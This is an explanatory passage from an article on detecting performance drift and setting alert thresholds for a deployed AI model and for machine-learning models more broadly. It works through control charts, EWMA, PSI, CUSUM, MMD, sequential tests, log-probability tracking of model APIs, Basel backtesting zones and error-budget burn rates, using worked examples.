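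Slices give the operator a closer look at a smaller sample. If the assistant gets worse only at parcel questions, and their failure rate rises from 23% to 33%, the overall rate rises by one point, or 1.5 standard errors. The shop reviews only about 100 parcel questions a day, so the parcel line has a standard error of 4.2 points, but the ten-point rise is 2.4 standard errors and therefore easier to see. If every kind of question had worsened by one point instead, the overall line would have shown the change more clearly. Adding slices also adds false alarms. With 20 slices and a 95% range on each, an average of one slice a day will fall outside its range by chance.

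### Release marks

A release mark is a vertical line on the chart showing when somebody changed the system. It should cover more than model changes, because a new prompt, a different agent program, an updated judge or a changed set of test questions can also move the trend line.

MarginLab's tracker badly needs such marks because the system under test keeps changing. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes the company as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code. Commenters on frontpage wanted to see those versions on the chart. In the same discussion, a Claude Code team member wrote that a fault had entered the harness (the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools) on 26 January and that the team removed it on 28 January.

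With those dates marked, a reader could have checked whether the pass rate fell between them. The check would have been weak, because three days give at most 150 runs, too few to distinguish a drop smaller than about eight points from noise. The fault is also unlikely to explain the whole monthly drop. To lower the average of 655 runs by four points on its own, it would have had to lower the pass rate by more than 17 points on each of the three days.

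Marks also show where a baseline ends. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown uses the median pass rate from each model version's first 14 days as its baseline. This was about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. If Brown had kept the Opus 4.6 baseline, Opus 4.7 could have dropped ten percentage points and still looked normal.

Restarting the baseline when a new model version launches can hide a problem with that version. If the shop's new version fails in 9% of conversations from its first day, 9% becomes the baseline, and later comparisons against it won't show a problem. The shop should therefore also compare the new baseline with the old one at the version change, and keep its promised limit of 10% fixed whichever baseline it uses.

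A score that combines several tests can jump because of how it is calculated. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5*, a page from another public tracker, listed a combined score of 94 out of 100 for the model, with a margin of 2.3, at one reading. The tracker leaves out any test suite that is missing or out of date and reweights the rest. For example, if three equally weighted suites score 98, 94 and 90, the combined score is 94. If the third suite fails to run one night, the combined score rises to 96 even though the model has not improved. AI Stupid Level also counts each suite's history only from the start of the current tests, which avoids comparing scores on different questions but leaves a shorter trend line.

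### The exponentially weighted moving average

A single-day limit ignores the days before, and a seven-day window counts a value from last Monday as much as today's. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent days more weight without forgetting the older ones at once:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

Here x_t is today's rate, z_(t−1) is yesterday's average, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The average starts at the baseline μ. With λ = 0.2, today's rate counts for 20% of the average, yesterday's for 16%, the day before's for 12.8%, and so on.

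The average is less noisy than the daily values, so it can have tighter limits. If the daily values are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, λ² + λ²(1 − λ)² + λ²(1 − λ)⁴ + …, which adds up to λ/(2 − λ). The control limits are therefore

μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

where L sets how many standard deviations the average may wander. (In the first few days the exact limits are a little narrower.)

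For the shop, μ is 5%, σ is 0.69 points and L is 3. With λ = 0.2, the square root is one third and the upper limit is 5.69%. Suppose the true failure rate rises to 6% and stays there. The expected average is 5.20% on the first day, then 5.36, 5.49, 5.59 and 5.67%, and it crosses the limit on day 6 at 5.74%. A three-sigma limit on single days would be 7.07%. With a true rate of 6%, the daily value exceeds that limit on only about one day in twelve, so the shop would wait nearly two weeks on average for an alarm.

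This is how the method would have handled the shop's bad week, first on the raw values and then with the weekend correction:

| Day | Raw rate | EWMA of raw rates | Corrected rate | EWMA of corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.0% | 5.00% | 5.4% | 5.08% |
| Tuesday | 5.4% | 5.08% | 5.8% | 5.22% |
| Wednesday | 5.1% | 5.08% | 5.5% | 5.28% |
| Thursday | 5.9% | 5.25% | 6.3% | 5.48% |
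| Friday | 6.3% | 5.46% | 6.7% | **5.73%** |
| Saturday | 6.8% | **5.73%** | 5.8% | 5.74% |
| Sunday | 7.4% | **6.06%** | 6.4% | **5.87%** |

The average of the raw values crosses 5.69% on Saturday, a day before the shop's original rule fired. If the shop does have the weekend rhythm, the corrected line crosses on Friday, so the operator learns of it before the weekend.

The choice of λ depends on the size of the change the shop wants to catch. This table gives the day on which the expected average crosses its limit after a lasting step, with L = 3 throughout:

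| λ | Upper limit | Step to 5.5% | Step to 6% | Step to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single days) | 7.07% | Never | Never | Day 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.19% | Never | Never | Day 1 |
| 0.2 | 5.69% | Never | Day 6 | Day 1 |
| 0.05 | 5.33% | Day 22 | Day 8 | Day 2 |

"Never" means that the average's expected value settles below the limit, although the average will sometimes cross it by chance. A small λ can find a rise of half a point that the other settings would probably miss for a long time, but it detects a severe failure a day later than they do. The shop could run λ = 0.05 alongside a single-day limit to catch both kinds of change, although the two rules together would raise more false alarms than either would alone.

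## How drift is detected statistically

Control limits work on a single number, such as the shop's failure rate. Many teams have no graded answers, or get them too late, so they look for changes in the data itself. A drift detector computes how far current data lies from the baseline and raises an alert if the distance is larger than chance would explain.

### Comparing the current mix with the baseline

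Suppose the shop sorts customers' messages by length. In the baseline, 50% were short, 30% medium and 20% long. This week the shares are 40, 30 and 30%. The population stability index (PSI) sums up the difference as

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

where p is a bin's share in the baseline, q its share now, and ln the natural logarithm:

| Bin | Baseline p | Now q | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
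| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Long | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Sum | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a loss in one bin can't cancel a gain in another. A ten-point change counts for more in a small bin than in a large one.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) identifies a 1994 book by Edward Lewis as the earliest known reference to the index. Lewis considered the population similar enough to leave the model alone if the value was below 0.10, and materially changed if it was above 0.25. Banks often turn this rule of thumb into colours. By the same rule, the shop can ignore its value of 0.063.

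Unlike PSI, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes account of the order of the bins. For each message length, the shop works out what share of the baseline messages were no longer than that, and what share of this week's. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. At the top of the short bin they are 50% and 40%, and at the top of the medium bin 80% and 70%, so the gap is ten percentage points. With exact word counts, the shop wouldn't need bins. The test makes little sense for categories without a natural order, such as whether a customer applied for a loan in a branch, online or by phone. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give that example in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. They also suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. Here it is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90%, which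 is much easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.063.

Length says little about what customers are asking. For that, the shop can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns so that similar texts get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares whole groups of messages:

1. Choose a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two messages, for example from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.
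2. Average the score over pairs of baseline messages, over pairs of current messages, and over mixed pairs with one message from each group.
3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is the squared discrepancy.

If the average similarity is 0.60 and 0.62 within the two groups and 0.55 for mixed pairs, the result is 0.12. Without drift, mixed pairs should be about as similar as pairs from the same group, and the result should be close to zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the shop runs a permutation test, shuffling the messages between the two groups at random, say 1,000 times, and recalculating the result each time. If only three of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is 0.3%. MMD can detect changes that no single feature shows, but the outcome depends on the kernel.

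### How large the distance is without drift

A sample never matches its baseline exactly, and because PSI can't be negative, sampling noise always pushes it up. Potgieter and colleagues treat the baseline as exactly known, which is reasonable if it comes from a large dataset. For n cases in B bins, n × PSI then approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so

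average PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1)/n

With ten bins and 50 cases, that is 9/50 = 0.18. A common alarm threshold is 0.2, so a perfectly stable system sits just below it on an average day. With 1,000 cases the average is 0.009, and the same threshold is 22 times the noise. (A small baseline sample adds noise of its own.)

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several sizes and counted how often PSI reached 0.25, Lewis's level for rebuilding a model. These are their results for ten equally large bins:

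| Cases | No shift | True PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

The false alarms in the middle column are a clear fault. It is more debatable whether the low figures on the right are one too. Potgieter and colleagues count them as a fault because the rule hardly ever flags a moderate shift in a large sample. But with 500 cases the computed PSI settles near its true value of 0.1, and Lewis never said that 0.1 called for a new model.

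Instead of using a fixed threshold, an operator can find one by simulation. In the method du Pisanie and colleagues give, the operator draws n cases at random from the baseline shares, computes the distance, repeats this many times, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The method works for any of these distances. For PSI with the shop's three length bins, the threshold is about 0.12 for 50 messages and 0.006 for 1,000. The shop's 0.063 is therefore unremarkable in a sample of 50 but overwhelming evidence of a change in a sample of 1,000.

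In very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its credit model and are 50.5% male now, with 100,000 people in each sample. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although the change is too small to justify rebuilding the model.

Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, such as five percentage points, rather than whether it has moved at all. The statistic is Σ (q − p)²/p, which is 0.07 for the shop's messages. Its alarm limit depends on the sample size, the number of bins and δ. The calculation is sound, but someone still has to choose δ by deciding how much change the business can accept.

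### Adding up small departures with CUSUM

All these tests compare two heaps of data and ignore the order in which the cases arrived. To catch a small change that persists, the shop can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is today's failure rate, μ the baseline, and k an allowance for ordinary noise. Days above μ + k push the sum up, days below pull it down, and it never goes below zero. An alert follows when it passes a limit h. A usual choice is half a standard deviation for k and five standard deviations for h. The shop's daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.69 points, so k is 0.35 and h is 3.45. In its bad week the sum develops like this:

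| Day | Failure rate | x − μ − k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.0% | −0.35 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 5.4% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wednesday | 5.1% | −0.25 | 0 |
| Thursday | 5.9% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Friday | 6.3% | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Saturday | 6.8% | 1.45 | 2.95 |
| Sunday | 7.4% | 2.05 | **5.00** |

The alert comes on Sunday, a day later than with the exponentially weighted moving average. The sum also shows roughly when the trouble started, because it was last at zero on Wednesday. An operator would first check changes made on Wednesday night or Thursday.

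One week is a poor basis for choosing between methods. Engineers compare them by *average run length*, the average number of points until an alert. Without a change it measures the time between false alarms and should be long. After a change it measures the delay and should be short. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives these values for a chart with three-sigma limits and for a CUSUM with the settings above (the failure rates are the shop's equivalents):

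| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shop's true failure rate | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 5.7% | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and still detects a one-sigma shift in a quarter of the time. The three-sigma chart is faster only for large jumps, so people often run both, according to the textbook. A moving average tuned to the same false-alarm rate as CUSUM has almost the same delays.

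These averages assume independent values, a known baseline, and one indicator with one value a day. If the shop runs 20 independent CUSUMs, it should expect a false alarm about every 23 days. A single CUSUM updated hourly would reach 465 points, the average interval between false alarms, in only 19 days.

When the shop repairs a problem by going back to its old prompt, it can restart the sum at h/2 instead of zero to find out sooner whether that helped. This cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 to 6.4 points, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 points.

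Unlike CUSUM, which needs a fixed baseline, ADWIN (adaptive windowing) computes its baseline from recent values. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of these values and repeatedly checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If so, it drops the older part. The window grows while the system is stable, which makes the average more precise, and shrinks after a change. As with any rolling baseline, the new level then becomes the norm.

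### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check. An operator who tests a fresh batch every day for 30 days has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians have developed tests that limit the overall false-alarm rate however many times the operator checks, and these are easiest to understand as bets.

The shop starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that its failure rate has risen from 5 to 9%. Whenever a graded conversation turns out to be a failure, it multiplies its money by 0.09/0.05 = 1.8. Whenever one passes, it multiplies by 0.91/0.95, or about 0.958. If the true rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

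0.05 × 1.8 + 0.95 × 0.958 = 1

so the bet is fair. A theorem called Ville's inequality puts the chance that a fair bet *ever* turns €1 into €20 at no more than one in 20, however long it goes on. The shop can therefore check its balance after every conversation and raise an alert at €20, and the chance of ever raising a false one stays below 5%. If the rate really is 9%, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.0138 per conversation on average, and it takes about 220 conversations to reach €20. The shop grades 1,000 a day, so that is a matter of hours.

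The guarantee makes some drift harder to detect. If the rate rises only to 6%, the logarithm of the money falls by about 0.005 per conversation on average, so this bet will probably never raise the alarm. Practical methods therefore spread the money over several bets. A late change is also hard to detect, because after months of normal operation the €1 has shrunk to almost nothing and has to recover before it can reach €20.

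The shop could top the money up to €1 whenever it falls below. That turns the bet into a CUSUM, with the logarithm of the money as the sum and the top-up as the max(0, …). The guarantee weakens to a lower bound on the average run length, which is the average wait for a false alarm, because endless fresh starts will eventually produce one. With an alert at €365,000, that wait is at least 365,000 conversations, or a year, and the shop would still notice a rise to 9% after roughly 930 conversations.

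*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this type for deployed AI systems. It adapts to mild shifts in the inputs and raises an alarm for shifts it can't adapt to. It is also meant to identify whether the correct answers have changed or the inputs have become unlike those seen before.

### Five detectors on 30 days without drift

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated daily use to test how often common detectors raise false alarms. The simulation used the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 records and 14 features. Each day for 30 days, Singh drew a random batch from the same data that served as the baseline, so every alarm was false. In a further experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the batches by up to 20 years over ten days.

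Besides PSI (with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2), KS and MMD, the comparison covers two more detectors. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates directly how far apart two distributions are. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell baseline records from current ones and raises an alarm if it succeeds too well. The results are averages over five runs, with batches of 200 in the drift experiment:

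| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Drift days with an alarm, ages up 5 years | Ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |

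The 30 out of 30 for PSI is what the formula would lead one to expect. With 50 cases and ten bins, a single feature passes 0.2 on about 35% of days by chance. If the 14 features are independent and any one of them can set off the day's alarm, there will be a false alarm on 99.8% of days. (Singh doesn't explain how 14 features become one daily alarm.)

With batches of 100, however, the same calculation predicts about seven days, while Singh counted 29. Rare categories may explain the difference. If a category holds 2% of the baseline but is empty in today's batch, PSI is infinite, so software usually replaces the zero with a tiny number. If that number is 0.0001, the empty bin alone adds 0.105 to the index. Singh's limit of about 200 cases is therefore not a general rule, and a team with more bins or rarer categories may need far larger batches.

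Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) failed to detect even a 20-year shift in age. Singh attributes this to the default kernel. Age was the only one of the 14 features that shifted, so the 13 unchanged features may also have masked the change.

The other findings need more caution because the paper's text does not match its tables. Singh also ran KS, MMD and LSDD with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh claims that this substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. In the published tables, however, the false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for all three detectors at every batch size, and the table of drift results has no corrected rows. Singh also miscalculates the corrected threshold, giving 0.05/14 as roughly 0.007 when it is 0.0036; 0.007 would be right for seven features.

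Each detector had 1,500 days without drift (ten batch sizes × five runs × 30 days). A false-alarm rate of 5% a day should produce about 75 alarms, but Singh's tables imply 11 for KS, 17 for LSDD and nine for MMD. A rate of 0.7% would produce ten or 11, so the rows labelled as uncorrected may come from the corrected runs. If so, these detectors would raise more false alarms at their standard settings than the table suggests. The result for PSI doesn't depend on any of this, and it agrees with the theory and with the simulations by Potgieter and colleagues.

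### Detecting a silent change in a rented model

The shop rents its language model from a supplier, which can alter it without notice. In the shop's own traffic, the effects of such a change are hard to separate from the effects of changes in what customers ask. The shop can avoid this problem by sending the same test prompt repeatedly and comparing the responses.

A changed reply is not enough to show drift, because language models usually pick each token at random according to probabilities. Some suppliers also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which hold much more information than the token itself. Even these vary slightly from one request to the next, partly because the server processes each request together with other customers' requests.

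In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes by comparing average log-probabilities. They send the single letter "x" ten times before a suspected change and ten times after, each time requesting one token and recording the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then average each token's log-probability within each group and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A permutation test shows whether this difference is larger than the usual fluctuation.

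To measure the test's sensitivity, researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models, 290 in all. Some copies had a little extra training, while others had random noise added to their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or some weights removed. The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test value than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

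| Method | AUC | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token replies to 25 prompts by MMD | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's average lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it is much better at finding tiny changes. It reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions needed about a sixteenth to be removed and the comparison of replies needed half. It could often detect a single step of extra training. All the methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a lighter form of training that changes a model far less.

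The 14 cents covers only one request an hour. A full test needs ten new requests, so a result takes most of a working day. That is still fast and cheap for an operator that would otherwise have to infer the change from its failure rate.

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one supplier) every hour for over four months. Using a very strict threshold, a jump of 12 standard deviations, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. Two suppliers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two didn't reply.

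Log-probability tracking requires the supplier to return the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the replies. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero, so the model should always choose the likeliest token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations determine which one the model chooses. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie, after which it chooses the same token every time.

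Such prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, are surprisingly easy to find. The method sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. It samples each of five such prompts 50 times as a baseline and then three times at every check. One prompt would not be enough because, with two tied tokens, three draws from an unchanged model are all the same a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or one in 1,024.

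On a similar set of altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The best earlier method that used only replies reached an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67. The newer method can't be used on every endpoint, because the search found border inputs on only 73 to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how much effort went into the search.

In a field test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The supplier's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters were redirected to an entirely different model with 14 billion. A change counted as lasting if it followed at least four days without a detected change and persisted for at least four more. This rule filters out false alarms, but an operator using it would learn of a swapped model four days late.

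Both methods look only at the beginning of a reply, so they could miss changes such as a new limit on answer length. A supplier that wanted to hide a change could also try to recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model.

### Why a detected change need not be harmful

None of these detectors measures quality. Suppose 45% of the shop's questions are about orders, 45% about products and 10% about lost parcels, with failure rates of 3, 3 and 23%. Here are five events as they would appear in the PSI of the question mix, in a test of the supplier's model and in the graded conversations:

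| Event | PSI | Model test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike raises parcel questions to 30% | 0.27 | No change | 9% |
| An advertising campaign raises product questions to 68% and leaves order questions at 22% | 0.26 | No change | 5% |
| The shop shortens its return period | 0 | No change | 9% |
| The supplier releases a worse model version | 0 | Change | 9% |
| The supplier moves the same model to different servers | 0 | Change | 5% |

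The strike and the campaign have almost the same PSI, but only the strike does damage. The new return period does as much damage as the strike, and neither detector flags it. A model test can also flag trivial changes. In one case that Chauvin and colleagues recorded with log-probability tracking, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the service had made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens.

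When the mix of questions shifts, the shop can estimate the effect on the overall failure rate before anyone grades a conversation. It multiplies the change in each kind of question's share by that kind's usual failure rate and adds up the results. This gives 0.20 × 23% − 0.20 × 3% = 4 points for the strike and zero for the campaign. Potgieter and colleagues use a similar calculation to derive a worst case for loan defaults. Applied to the shop, it means that if no share moves by more than five points, the overall failure rate can't move by more than 0.05 × (3 + 3 + 23), or about 1.5 points. Both calculations assume that the failure rate for each kind of question stays the same, but concept drift changes those rates.

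Shifts can also cancel each other out. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a group of borrowers in which two attributes changed while the overall default risk stayed about the same. An analyst who watched only the average risk would have missed both shifts and been unprepared if one of them had later reversed.

The shop can settle such questions within a day by grading more conversations. A lender can't, so it has to rely largely on the shift itself when deciding whether to rebuild its model.

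## How the boundaries between green, amber and red are set

The shop quickly chose to start amber at two points above the baseline and red at the 10% it had promised management. Other teams copy a convention, start from the errors they are willing to make, work from a budget of permitted failures, or weigh the consequences of acting against those of failing. The choice of method can change the same week from green to red.

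Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people who work on machine learning systems for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Respondents often found monitoring tools complicated to configure, particularly when setting alert thresholds, and some complained of alert fatigue.

### Conventions and fixed rules

The best-known convention is Lewis's for the population stability index (PSI), which sets boundaries at 0.10 and 0.25 and calls for investigation of values in between. Potgieter and colleagues object that he did not tie these numbers to a particular size of shift or to sampling error. The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of bins. In their simulations of 50 cases without a shift, it fell from 23.6% with ten bins to 2.3% with five.

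Software companies have adopted the convention with their own changes. Under Lewis's rule, an analyst should look into a feature with a PSI of 0.22. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* classes any value of 0.2 or higher as a severe difference. The default threshold in DataRobot's *Data drift* is 0.15, so the same feature would be red if it is important to the model and yellow if not. Qlik's *Monitoring data drift in deployed models* recommends retraining only above 0.25.

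When a system is stable, PSI tends to fall as the sample grows, because sampling noise adds less to it. Minitab says instead that PSI tends to rise with sample size, and suggests that larger samples may therefore need higher thresholds.

A fixed rule can also count events. DataRobot's *Deployment dashboard* publishes this table of colours (shortened here):

| Colour | Service health, last 24 hours | Data drift | Accuracy | Action |
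|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No 4xx or 5xx errors | No feature has shifted | Similar to launch | None |
| Yellow | At least one 4xx error, no 5xx | A less important feature has shifted | Has declined | Monitor |
| Red | At least one 5xx error | An important feature has shifted | Has declined severely | Act immediately |

A 4xx error means a problem with the request, and a 5xx error means the prediction server failed. One customer's faulty script can therefore turn a healthy service yellow, and one server error turns it red for a day. DataRobot's newer page, *Deployment service health*, gives the same rule.

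The trouble with counting single errors is that busy services have more of them. If a server fails on one request in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure among n requests is

1 − 0.99999ⁿ

That is 1% for a service with 1,000 requests a day and 63% for one with 100,000. The second service would be red on most days even though both are equally reliable, and its operators would soon stop responding to red immediately.

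For some events, a count of one is still the right boundary. If the shop's assistant reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the team doesn't need a significance test to know that something is wrong. A fixed rule is also easy to explain, and a team can use it on the first day, before it has any past data.

### Boundaries from error rates

Bank supervisors have used coloured zones with known error rates since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, set them out in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Each day a bank's risk model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The supervisor counts the *exceptions*, the days on which the loss was larger than forecast, over the last 250 or so trading days (roughly a year). A count of up to four is green, five to nine is yellow (amber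 in the current rules), and ten or more is red.

A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions this gives 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore leaves green 10.8% of the time through bad luck alone.

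For a worse model, the supervisor replaces 0.01 with the true exception rate and 0.99 with its complement. The probability tables in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lead to these results:

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
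| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the permitted rate stays green 44% of the time and almost never turns red. Supervisors would have to reject every model with two or more exceptions to let fewer than 5% of such models pass, but they would then also reject 71% of correct models. The Basel Committee cites this trade-off as its reason for not using a single threshold. Red covers results that a correct model would hardly ever produce, and amber covers results that could come from either a correct or an incorrect model.

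Amber officially begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which the chance of *that many or fewer* is at least 95%. That number is five, for which the chance is 95.9%. The false-alarm rate is the chance of five or more exceptions, 10.8%, because five is already amber. The definition is easy to misread as implying a rate of about 4%, which is the chance of six or more.

Each exception in the amber band raises the capital a bank must hold. That capital is proportional to the bank's forecast losses, and under the current rules the multiplier is 1.50 in green, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across amber, and is 2.00 in red. Amber starts at 1.70 because five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the forecast has to be about 13% larger to cover the missing percentage point, and raising 1.50 by 13% gives 1.70.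 A bank in amber can argue that its model is sound, but it bears the burden of proof.

The test also has two weaknesses that would matter on an AI dashboard. It reacts slowly. If a correct model suddenly starts producing exceptions on 3% of days, the expected count in the window rises by only 0.02 a day, so it takes 125 trading days to go from 2.5 to five. The test also treats days as independent, but the Basel Committee acknowledges that a market upheaval can cause a series of exceptions for the same reason, which may call for a different response than ten separate faults.

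With the same percentages, the shop's amber band would begin at 62 failures in 1,000 graded conversations (6.2%) and its red band at about 77 (7.7%). An assistant that fails in 8% of conversations would be red, although that is still within the 10% the shop promised. Error rates are good for deciding whether the assistant has changed, but they don't show whether the change matters.

Potgieter and colleagues try to answer both questions by basing the colours on δ, their tolerance for the shift in each category's share. The operator also chooses a multiple of δ, say 2δ, that counts as too large a shift, and two error rates, such as a 5% chance of red when the shift is only δ and a 10% chance of green when it is 2δ. These choices, together with the sample size and the number of categories, determine the two boundaries.

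This approach is easier to defend than using 0.10 and 0.25, but the recommended way to choose δ undoes part of the benefit. It sets δ at a multiple of the sampling error, 0.7 in the paper's banking examples, so the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers spread evenly over 20 categories, amber corresponds to a shift of about 15 borrowers per category, out of 500, and red to about 31. Even the red shift is only about 0.3% of all borrowers in each category, which hardly justifies rebuilding a model. With five equal categories and the same settings, the formulas imply that a population that hasn't shifted would be rated amber or red about 45% of the time. An operator who wants the tolerance to reflect business needs should fix δ in percentage points and check what error rates the sample size allows.

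### Boundaries from a failure budget

Site reliability engineers usually begin with a promise to users. Suppose a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. With ten million requests in that time, 10,000 may fail, and engineers call this allowance the *error budget*. The *burn rate* is the speed at which the service uses it up:

burn rate = current failure rate / permitted failure rate

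At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. A burn rate of 14.4 corresponds to a failure rate of 1.44%, and one hour at that rate uses 14.4/720 = 2% of the budget. About 13,900 requests arrive in that hour and 200 of them fail, out of the 10,000 failures the budget allows. If nobody stepped in, the budget would run out in 50 hours.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (SLO stands for service level objective, the promise) recommends four alerts as a starting point. A page interrupts an engineer at once, and a ticket can wait until the next working day:

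| Burn rate above | Measured over | And also over | Failure rate, for a 99.9% promise | Budget would last | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1.44% | 50 hours | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 0.6% | 5 days | Page |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 0.3% | 10 days | Ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 0.1% | 30 days | Ticket |

Several alerts are necessary because any single one can miss problems. In Google's example, a lone alert set at a burn rate of 36 over one hour would never fire at a burn rate of 35, which would exhaust the whole error budget in 20.5 hours. The simplest alternative is to alert whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes exceeds 0.1%, but then a team could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its reliability target.

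The alert also comes sooner when the fault is worse. The time to an alert is the window multiplied by the alert's burn-rate threshold and divided by the actual burn rate. In a complete outage the burn rate is 1,000, so the one-hour alert goes off after 60 × 14.4/1,000 = 0.86 minutes.

Copying Google's numbers to an AI system can produce an alert that never fires. The shop promised that no more than 10% of conversations would go wrong. Even if every conversation failed, the burn rate would be 100/10 = 10, which is below Google's threshold of 14.4. Google warns about this problem for services with a 90% target. The alert at a burn rate of 6 would fire only once 60% of conversations were failing. The shop would have to choose lower burn rates and longer windows.

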